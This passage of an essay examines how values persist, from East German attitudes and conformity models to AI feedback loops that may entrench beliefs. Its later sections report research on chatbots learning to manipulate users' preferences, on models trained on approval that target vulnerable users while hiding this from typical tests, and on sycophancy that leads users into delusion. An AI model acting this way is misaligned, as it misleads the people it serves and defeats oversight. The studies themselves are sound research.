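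Between 1997 and 2002 the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that if it kept shrinking at that rate, East and West would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones joining the survey.

That estimate now looks too short. When the survey repeated the five questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 on only one, support for the unemployed. At the pace of those 15 years, East and West would take another 98 years to agree about support for the sick, and another 208 to agree about support for people needing care. Individuals' views had almost stopped converging, so most of the remaining change came from younger generations replacing older ones. Some of the difference persisted even among people born in the 1990s.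 Those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to provide for families and the old, whereas being born in an eastern state made no clear difference. Some of the earlier convergence had come from West Germans moving towards the eastern view.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, question whether the division was a natural experiment. They show that many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the war, that the war and the occupying armies affected the two halves differently, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who left were those who most disliked a powerful state, East Germans would have favoured one even if communism had persuaded nobody. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated part of this objection.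 A difference due only to who had left should not have shrunk as individuals grew used to the new system, but the difference did shrink at first. Migration therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

East Germany is a hard test of whether a belief can outlive the state that taught it, because a rival system with its own schools, newspapers and welfare offices took over at once. The old view lost ground, but more slowly than the first estimates implied, and it reached some people who had never lived under the regime, mostly through their families.

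### Whether stable surroundings preserve tradition

Researchers use models of cultural evolution to study why some customs outlast others. If conditions stay much as they were in their grandparents' day, people do well to copy their grandparents, since whatever worked then probably still works. Inherited habits are a worse guide when conditions keep changing. Societies with stable surroundings should therefore come to value tradition more and change more slowly.

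Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900, and matched these histories to the ancestors of people alive today. Populations whose ancestors had lived through more climate instability attached less importance to maintaining traditions and customs. The pattern appeared both between countries and between ethnic groups in the same country.

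The second of these comparisons is in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found that the code behind the results for individuals often did not do what the article described. When they changed the code to match the text, the effect was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied that their published tables were correct and that the critics had chosen more restricted samples. They have since issued a correction that deals with some of the discrepancies. In the 2026 version of their critique, Bertoli and colleagues maintain that several others remain, affecting a substantial share of the observations, and describe the true relationship as "more nuanced". It is plausible that stability favours tradition, but this comparison is shaky evidence for it.

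It matters for the long run because, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, a society could reach a point where it has no major technologies left to invent. Each generation would then live in much the same world as the last, and according to the theory, tradition is strongest under those conditions. Every society studied so far has been far from that point.

### Maps that mislead

Studies like these share a statistical weakness. Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so 300 towns are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. If one trait fades gradually from north to south and an unrelated trait does too, the two will correlate strongly, and a standard significance test will indicate that such a match would almost never occur by chance.

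In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three basic checks for such spatial trends to 25 persistence studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. A year later, Kelly replaced the historical cause in each of twenty studies with artificial noise that had the same geographical pattern. Few of the original causes did substantially better than the noise. Conley and Kelly developed placebo tests on the same principle in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024).

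These results are a reason to doubt any single finding of this kind, though they do not refute all of them. The pogrom study is partly protected because it compares towns about 20 miles apart, and a trend running across all of Germany would barely change over that distance. Giuliano and Nunn's comparison between countries seems more vulnerable, because neighbouring countries tend to share both a climate and many customs.

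### How slowly a belief would have to leak away

Even if the pogrom study is right, six centuries is very short compared with the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues consider. Over such a span, even small losses in each generation add up. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years, the number of people who hold a belief falls to a fixed share *r* of its previous level each generation, and nobody joins from outside. After *n* generations, the share of holders left is *r* to the power *n*. If *r* is 95%, half of them are gone after 13.5 generations, or about 340 years.

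| Holders lost per generation | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 165 years |
| 5% | about 340 years |
| 1% | about 1,700 years |
| 0.1% | about 17,000 years |
| 0.0017% | about 1 million years |

A finding of persistence over 600 years is therefore compatible with quite rapid loss. If everybody in one town held a belief and nobody in another did, and the difference shrank by 5% per generation, the towns would still differ by 29 percentage points after six centuries, which an economist could easily detect. After two thousand years, they would differ by less than 2 points.

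To keep half of its holders for a million years, a belief could lose only about one holder in 58,000 per generation. Digital copies with error correction might achieve that, but parents and teachers probably could not. If beliefs lost holders at a constant rate, persuasion without upkeep could not lock in a society's values for that long.

### When people copy the majority

Beliefs do not simply leak, however, because people also pick them up from those around them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, modelled what happens when people are disproportionately inclined to copy the majority. With a constant loss added, the model is

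x' = x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1) − mx

where *x* is the share of people who hold the belief in one generation, *x'* the share in the next, *D* the pull of the majority and *m* the share of holders lost each generation.

The middle term is based on a model in which each child observes three adults chosen at random. If two of them hold the belief, a child who copied one at random would have about a 67% chance of adopting it. Conformity raises that chance by *D*/3, so with *D* at 0.3 it becomes about 77%. If only one adult holds the belief, conformity lowers the chance by the same amount, from about 33% to 23%. Averaged over every possible trio, conformity adds holders when the belief is in the majority and removes them when it is in the minority.

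The share stays constant when conformity recruits exactly as many people as the belief loses, which requires D(1 − x)(2x − 1) = m. This has two solutions:

x = (3 ± √(1 − 8m/D)) / 4

With *D* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.02, they are about 92% and 58%. The higher one is stable, because if the share slips a little below 92%, conformity brings in more people than leave and the share recovers. The lower one is a tipping point. Below 58%, the belief dwindles to nothing, even if a majority still holds it.

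The left-hand side of the condition is largest when three quarters of people hold the belief, where it equals *D*/8. A belief can therefore last indefinitely only if *m* is no more than *D*/8. In this example that is 3.75%, about 2,200 times the 0.0017% of the previous calculation, so a belief can lose 2% of its holders every generation and still last indefinitely.

Above the limit, conformity only slows a belief's decline, though it may slow it a great deal. At a loss of 4% per generation with no conformity, a belief that everyone held would fall to half the population after 17 generations. With *D* at 0.3, this would take about 90 generations, or more than two thousand years.

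The German towns loosely fit this picture. If every newcomer counts as a lost believer, the loss before 1820 was 2% per generation, which is below the limit of 3.75%, and the 10% that Voigtländer and Voth assume for later generations is well above it. But nobody has measured *D* in these towns, and some newcomers presumably brought antisemitism with them.

The model's most important omission is shocks. It assumes that *m* never changes, but wars, epidemics, conquests and new technologies can make a belief lose many of its holders within a few years. In the example, losing 37% of its holders at once would take the belief's share from 92% to below the tipping point, and conformity would then work against it. For an even chance of avoiding such a shock for a million years, the risk per generation would have to be below about 0.0017%, the same figure as before.

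The model also assumes that children sample the whole society. Real people mostly copy those near them, so a rejected belief can survive in a valley or a sect where most people hold it, and spread again from there. The model's children also ignore how a belief works out for the people who hold it, which the Hanseatic merchants seem to have taken into account. Finally, the equation counts a belief's holders but doesn't measure whether they still mean the same thing by it. People could profess a creed for a thousand years while its content changed completely.

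The model also includes nobody trying to keep the belief alive. A school system or a widely used source of answers could do this without punishing anyone, either by reducing the routine losses or by winning people back after a shock before the share of believers fell below the tipping point. To keep the belief alive for a million years, it would have to succeed after every large shock and survive them all with its own aims unchanged.

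## Chatbots that learn people's views and repeat them back

A widely used source of answers could keep a belief in circulation without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. People read the models' answers, and some change their minds. Developers then train the next models on what those people go on to write and prefer, which creates a feedback loop.

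In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues propose that the loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief and grow ever more confident in it. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model shows clearly how the loop could work, but the evidence that it is already happening is weak.

### How the double-counting works

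Suppose 100 people want to know the temperature of a lake. In each round, everyone takes one measurement, which is right on average but has random error. Each person averages their own measurements to get a private estimate. This estimate becomes more reliable as measurements accumulate, so the number of measurements can represent the person's confidence in it.

Everyone also consults the same AI system. The AI combines the users' beliefs into one answer. Each user then combines that answer with their private estimate to form an overall belief, which the paper calls an aggregate belief. Both steps follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, so a more confident belief counts for more. In each later round, the AI learns the users' overall beliefs, since it has no access to their private estimates, and both steps repeat.

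Two trust weights control how strongly beliefs flow round the loop. The first, λ1, is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and the second, λ2, is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 takes the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 discounts it to a tenth. Leaving aside any measurements the AI makes itself, the rules are:

- each user's confidence = own measurements so far + λ2 × the AI's confidence in the previous round
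- the AI's confidence = λ1 × the combined confidence of all users in the previous round

Users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as evidence from an independent source. Someone who thinks the lake is 15 degrees tells the AI, and its answer then leans slightly towards 15. The user takes the answer as confirmation and becomes more confident. The AI picks up the extra confidence and passes it to everyone else, although nobody has taken a new measurement.

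Whether this matters in the long run depends on a threshold. If *N* counts the users and the AI together, there are *N* − 1 users, and the loop amplifies itself when

(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, one unit of confidence held by every user becomes 100 × 0.11 = 11 units in the AI, which then returns 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 units to each user. The trip takes two rounds, so recycled confidence grows by the square root of 1.21, or 1.1, per round. Small changes in trust make an enormous difference:

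| Both trust weights | Units returned per unit sent | Growth factor per round | Effect after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | shrinks to about 1/38,000 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | no change |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 1.1 | grows about 13,800 times |

Over the same 100 rounds, each user's own evidence grows only from one measurement to 100. Above the threshold, new measurements therefore count for less and less, and the group's belief stops changing before it reaches the truth. Below the threshold, the influence of recycled beliefs fades and everyone ends up with the right answer.

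In the printed theorem, the private estimates fail to converge on the truth. This is a slip, because a private estimate averages more and more unbiased measurements and so converges whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix is about the error in the aggregate belief, which is what the argument depends on.

If the AI treats every extra user as extra evidence, a billion users make the threshold almost impossible to avoid. If it instead averages its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and the loop amplifies itself only when λ2 exceeds 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows.

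### How wrong the group ends up, and for how long

The theorem shows that the group almost certainly won't converge on exactly the right answer, but not how far off it will be. In the example, the error is small. The final belief is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the weights falling by about a tenth each round, and it is roughly as accurate as a simple average of 2,100 measurements. Its typical error is less than a quarter that of someone who measured alone for 100 rounds.

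The group's confidence is much further off. After 100 rounds, each user is as confident as about 750,000 measurements would justify, and this figure grows by 10% each round while the accuracy stays the same.

The loop does more damage if the early evidence is biased, because the first 20 rounds determine about 85% of the final belief. If all the thermometers read too high during those rounds and someone then repaired them, most of the error would be permanent. For someone measuring alone, the same error would shrink towards zero as correct readings accumulated. Most societies have started with a shared mistake, and a loop like this is most dangerous under that condition.

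"For good" also depends on continued trust in the AI. The appendix extends the result to trust that varies between users and changes slowly, provided it always stays above the threshold. Suppose the users in the example halved their trust in the AI after round 100. Within 40 more rounds, beliefs left over from the first 100 would make up less than a tenth of each user's total confidence, and the group would be moving towards the truth again. The recovery is quick because these users remember their own measurements separately from what the AI told them, which real people find hard to do. Still, the belief in the model lasts only while people keep using the AI and trusting it.

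### A simulation with 100 agents

The formal model represents opinions as numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The agents debated four claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds: that public discourse had become stupider since 2016, that population decline was good for the young, that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

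In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and stated a view, and the agents then updated theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group lost most of its diversity of opinion and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions explain some of this. The experimenters told the agents that the authority had expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it, limited them to ten words, required an unambiguous stance and barred them from calling the issue complex. In one exchange, an agent with "slightly elevated trust" first said that Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. It then read one sentence from the authority about her resilience and dedication, which contained no new facts, and concluded that her resilience justified her decision. Few people would abandon a strong opinion so easily.

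Language models seem unusually easily swayed by the opinions around them. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini switched its stated opinion once roughly 40% to 50% of the agents around it disagreed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, notes that simulated people's responses correlate strongly with real people's but are often larger. Groups that include humans may also behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes experiments in which networks of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI kept more of it. The simulation therefore shows that a loop made of language models can converge, but it doesn't show that people would.

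In an earlier version of the simulation, simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The effect disappeared when Qiu and colleagues removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items, which suggests that the rule had caused it. They dropped the design and reported why.

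### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. Their version covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, then used a language model to extract more than five million concepts and arrange them in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific ideas at the tips. Two concepts are far apart if they share only a very broad theme, and diversity is high when concepts picked at random from users' messages tend to be far apart. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

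One hypothesis was that the diversity of value-laden concepts would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rise was statistically significant. People may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but Qiu and colleagues say this would not easily explain such a large difference on value-laden topics.

The other hypothesis was that the trend would bend downwards whenever a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. The main measure bent downwards at all three updates they could study, but at the last one, only two of the six measures they tried showed a significant fall.

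They then followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the change was not due to different people arriving. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07). The measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

Even a clear result would leave two gaps in the argument. First, the measure counts the subjects people raise but not the positions they take, so a million people arguing about abortion from every side would register as very little diversity. Second, a bend in the trend at an update shows at most that the new version changed how people used the chatbot. That could happen because the new version was better at coding or worse at poetry, even if it hadn't learned anyone's beliefs.

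Later studies give more reason for caution. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. Overall use changed considerably, but mostly because new users differed from earlier ones, and individuals changed very little. They also found that WildChat contains far too many expert users to represent the public. This is a particular problem for the lock-in analysis, which depends on WildChat's users resembling the wider population whose data OpenAI used for training.

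*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users settled into habitual phrasing within a few sessions. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing broke with the old pattern, and they seemed to start exploring again. The study covers how people word requests, not their values, but it shows that a new model can loosen habits as well as reinforce them.

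Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that chatbot companies could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning users to different versions. Getting such evidence may become harder with time. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether a population untouched by AI still exists to serve as a baseline, and describes the loop's long-run effects on behaviour as "genuinely unknown".

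### Training on approval

In a second form of the loop, chatbots learn from what people approve of. Developers commonly show people alternative answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give the kind they choose. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats people's preferences as a fixed target.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a system can earn approval by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to give. Training rewards both equally, so a system could learn to shape its users' preferences even though no developer asked for it. Judging the system by the preferences people started with rewards it for keeping them as they were, while judging it by the preferences they end up with rewards successful manipulation. Carroll and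 colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have missed the manipulation. Some safety measures helped, but others made the manipulation subtler.

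A milder version of the problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model absurdly flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The episode confirms that training on users' approval can make a model more flattering. It also shows that a developer can easily reverse the change once people notice it, though people noticed this one because it was sudden and crude.

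A slower change would be harder to detect from users' behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the lock-in study, models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The model is similar to the one-armed bandit model of the Beijing students. If the user remembers half of all failures as successes, an option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time. The user will then choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the option did work 70% of the time. An AI system that observes only the choices cannot distinguish these two people, however many choices it observes. If it uses the choices to infer what is good for the user, it will mistake the bias for a preference.

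Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is worse for the user but may be easier to detect. Biechy and colleagues prove that it can permanently trap someone in an inferior choice. A system can test for it by making that option fail many times in a row, because a strongly biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. The test is effective but rather unpleasant, since the system has to give people bad results on purpose. Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices.

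### Flattery

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and validate their opinions. It already appears to have led some users into delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) cites a support group's record of almost 300 people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. These cases involve a very small share of chatbot users, and case reports alone cannot establish that sycophancy was the cause.

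Chandra and colleagues therefore built a model in which they could vary how often a chatbot flatters its user. A simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports a fact chosen at random, while a flattering reply gives whatever evidence best supports the user's opinion, which may be invented. The user reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Within 100 exchanges, half of the users whose chatbot always flattered them became 99% sure of the wrong answer, compared with almost none of those whose chatbot was impartial. Even one flattering reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

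This model is also relevant to the assumption in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that users never take into account that the AI learned its answers partly from them. When Chandra and colleagues gave the model's users an accurate understanding of how a flattering chatbot behaves, delusions became much rarer. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were flattering. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and users stopped listening. Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth also helped, but a truthful flatterer could still mislead users by choosing which facts to mention. It misled the forewarned users more often than a flatterer that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

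Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 participants worked with AI agents on a version of a classic puzzle, where the goal is to find the hidden rule behind sequences such as 2, 4, 6. People usually test sequences that fit their first guess, so they grow surer of it without finding out whether it is right. An ordinary language model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. Participants who instead saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often.

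Flattery would still affect a society differently from the lock-in loop. In the loop that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes, chatbots repeat the crowd's opinion to each person, so everyone converges. Flattery instead reinforces each person's own opinion, so people who start out disagreeing grow surer of opposite things. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, some users became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending largely on how the conversation began. If chatbots flattered everyone, people might stop changing their minds but stay as divided as before. That would be epistemic entrenchment but not value lock-in, because the range of values would not narrow.

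It is hard to say precisely how much the leading models of late 2026 flatter. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that found flattery in 50% to 70% of responses across a range of leading models, and Batista and Griffiths published their study in February 2026. Developers have since replaced those models, but the incentive to flatter remains. People still tend to reward agreement, and in October 2026 Biechy and colleagues wrote that alignment methods still typically treat users' choices as a reliable guide to their preferences.

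### What could break the loop

Users in the lock-in model can learn only from their own measurements and the AI. They cannot look up the answer, and they suffer no consequences for being wrong. Talking to one another would not help, because they would double-count their friends' beliefs as well. Qiu and colleagues say they left out fact-checking by people and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people, and they consider it an open question how these would interact with the loop.

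One remedy is to train models to distinguish new evidence from repetition. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small language models, using reports labelled with their origins. Under ordinary training, eight repetitions of the same evidence moved the models' estimates by about as much as going from 50% to 73% certainty. The new method reduced this drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. All the reports were synthetic and accurately labelled, while most claims on the internet lack accurate labels. But the result suggests that engineers can fix double-counting when they know where information came from.

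*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* includes the outside world directly. In its model, three things keep moving: the values that suit a society's circumstances, the values a user holds, and the assistant's picture of the user's values. Circumstances pull the user forward with strength *w*, and the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture with strength *a*. The assistant updates the picture at rate *u*. If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values end up trailing behind them by

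lag = v(a + u) / (uw)

With the paper's standard settings (*a* and *u* at 0.1, *w* at 0.05), the lag is 40*v*, compared with 20*v* without an assistant. Raising the assistant's pull, *a*, to 0.5 increases the lag to 120*v*. If *a* is kept at 0.1 but the assistant updates its picture completely at every step, the lag is only 22*v*.

Values keep changing in all of these cases. They fall behind circumstances by a fixed distance and then keep pace, because circumstances keep influencing them. The lag would grow without limit only if *w* fell to zero. Flattery also makes matters worse because it keeps users from noticing that the assistant's picture of them is out of date, so they keep relying on it.

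The AI in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* begins with no opinion and amplifies whatever its users happened to believe early on. Real assistants, however, have leanings from their training data and their developers' choices. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI system that never learns from anyone but alters the messages people send one another, always with the same slight bias. The effect of this bias grows as people exchange opinions through the system, so whoever chooses the bias influences what the group ends up believing.

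How much this threatens values, as opposed to estimates of a lake's temperature, depends on *w*. People who keep measuring the lake can correct a wrong estimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* assumes that circumstances correct people's values in a similar way, by rewarding values that fit, but a society can prosper for centuries with values that its descendants find appalling.

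## Assistants built for rival worldviews, and why mistaken values are harder to correct than mistaken facts

A feedback loop between one chatbot and all its users would pull everybody towards the same view. In a piece of speculative fiction, Gooen instead imagines a society that divides into camps, each with its own assistant.

The story takes place in 2028 and assumes that AI systems broadly do what people intend. Supporters of Donald Trump mostly use an assistant called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle use DR-INTELLECT. Consulting firms sell managers confident versions with fancy graphics. The most accurate assistant, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and off-putting to talk to, so hardly anyone uses it except hedge funds and a few academics.

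People give their assistants money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its lead shrinks as the others adapt. All the assistants come to agree on precise, near-term questions, and their users end up well informed about those. On other questions, the losing assistants develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant, and their users remain as far apart as ever.

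The camps then compete for uncommitted people, because money wins more converts among them than among people already devoted to a camp. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, are fixed in a camp. When far more powerful AI arrives, each camp hands its resources to its assistant, and the assistants bargain over what to do with the future.

Nobody in the story punishes a user for switching. Several sets of values survive, so the outcome is less uniform than under a dictatorship. It could still be value lock-in, which does not require everyone to hold the same values. Unlike in China, the rich and well connected are as stuck as everyone else.

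The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. But it contains an argument that does not depend on its details. Competition makes assistants accurate on questions whose answers somebody will check, and nobody will check the answers to many of the questions that divide people.

### What events can and cannot correct

Reality-testing is the correction of a belief by events that contradict it. If engineers overestimate the strength of a steel beam, the bridge may fall, and people of every political camp can see that it has. Events may never contradict an evaluative belief in this way. If a society believes that the suffering of farm animals does not matter, its farms keep producing meat and none of its forecasts fail. The animals do suffer, but only someone who already thinks their suffering matters will see it as evidence that the society is wrong.

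Two assistants can bet on a factual disagreement, such as whether a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment within a year, because they can agree beforehand which statistic will settle it. No statistic would settle a disagreement about values, such as whether the gain to low-paid workers is worth the loss to small firms, so they can't bet on it.

Facts are not always easier to test than values. What would have happened under a different government is a factual question, but nobody can find out the answer. Someone who believes that money matters more than friendship, however, may get rich, feel lonely and think again. Experience can correct people's values when they bear the consequences themselves, but it is much less effective when the consequences fall on others.

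Events can also change values indirectly, because many values rest partly on factual beliefs that can turn out to be false. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,224 people. Correcting the conspiracy theories also improved attitudes to Jews among participants who had started out unfavourable to them. But the effect may be limited, because people who lose one reason for a value sometimes find another. In the German towns, hostility to Jews long outlived the accusation of well-poisoning.

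The victims of a bad norm can also complain or resist, and critics can point out that the norm contradicts its defenders' other beliefs. Slavery lasted a very long time despite both.

### The abolition of slavery

Many large societies of the past practised slavery, and most free people in them seem to have accepted it. British reformers began an organised campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. By the end of the twentieth century, no country legally recognised slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that history could well have gone otherwise.

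The main argument that abolition was not inevitable, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises it, is that an enduring and successful moral campaign against slavery began only once, even though people questioned slavery in several of the civilisations that depended on it and slaves periodically revolted. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns. MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath, and to how a particular group of people came together and chose this issue over others.

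After the British abolition movement spread, no other society could invent abolition independently, so the fact that it happened only once is weaker evidence that it depended on chance than it seems. The long wait beforehand is better evidence. As a very rough illustration, suppose five civilisations each had 2,000 years in which such a movement could have started, and it started in one of them. That is a 1% chance per civilisation per century. At this rate, five civilisations would have about a 60% chance of going another thousand years without abolition, but less than a 1% chance of going ten thousand. An event can therefore be a matter of chance over recorded history and nearly certain over a much longer period, as long as the civilisations stay independent and the chance does not fall. A world in which everyone consulted the same few assistants might not meet either condition.

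Critics object to what MacAskill's account of British abolition leaves out. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* reproduces a passage that sets aside resistance by enslaved people because its causes, in Brown's words, "do not seem particularly mysterious". Focusing on what is hard to explain is a reasonable way to study timing, since resistance was common long before the 1780s. But a cause that is always present can still be necessary, as oxygen is to a fire. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by force from 1791 onwards, without first persuading their owners. *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of the effective altruism movement to which MacAskill belongs, uses the same account to argue that his understanding of history is "strangely naive".

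John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had captained slave ships. Few people in England can have seen more of what the trade did to its victims. Yet according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade until the abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had known about the suffering for decades before he took it as evidence that the trade was wrong.

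The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. She finds that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. She puts more trust in methods that correct bias and in "experiments in living", in which people try a different way of life and others can see the results. Such experiments restore some reality-testing. If defenders of slavery predict that emancipation will bring ruin, a society that frees its slaves and prospers disproves that prediction, though it doesn't settle whether slavery is just. However, the United States is only one case, and an unusually violent one. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire by an act of Parliament in 1833, after decades of petitions and pamphlets, so argument may have counted for more there.

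Abolition is an imperfect test of whether values can become entrenched without coercion, because slavery depended on violence and force also helped to spread abolition. The British Navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trading, as HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts, and the United States fought a civil war. The closest parallel to a chatbot's users is the British public before the 1780s. For generations very few of them objected to slavery, though most owned no slaves and risked little by objecting.

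### What would count as a correction

Whether abolition corrected an error or only replaced one set of values with another depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong even when almost everybody approved of it, abolition replaced a false belief with a true one, and a society could be contentedly mistaken forever. Some realists add that people resist unjust institutions partly because of the injustice, which makes those institutions less stable. This would be a way of testing values against reality, but slavery lasted thousands of years, which suggests that the test is slow.

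Anti-realists think there are no moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Many would count a change of values as a correction if people would endorse it after learning the relevant facts, imagining the lives of those affected and removing contradictions from their beliefs. Approving of the change afterwards is not enough, because a convert to a murderous cult may look back on his old life with horror, as Newton did. By this standard, a slaveholder who knows all the facts, reasons consistently and still feels nothing for slaves has made no error, though anti-realists can condemn and fight him as fiercely as anyone. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, in which case people can correct the factual beliefs behind their values but not the values themselves.

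A realist would worry that every camp in Gooen's story may be wrong and that no event will reveal it. An anti-realist would worry more about how the camps formed their views. Both would object if an assistant hid facts from its users or steered them away from reflection. They would disagree about a camp whose values survived full information and honest reflection, because only the realist could say that it was still mistaken.

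### What a conversation with AI can change

AI could supply the missing challenge to people's views if it argued against them well enough. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it, with evidence tailored to each person. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched. The effect remained two months later, although only the first of the two experiments had a follow-up that long. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the dialogue and found that most worked.

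The journal *Science* issued a warning about the original paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data and that the screening of participants had not matched the paper's description. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and much the same results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

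Language models can be used to debunk false claims, but Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that the models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

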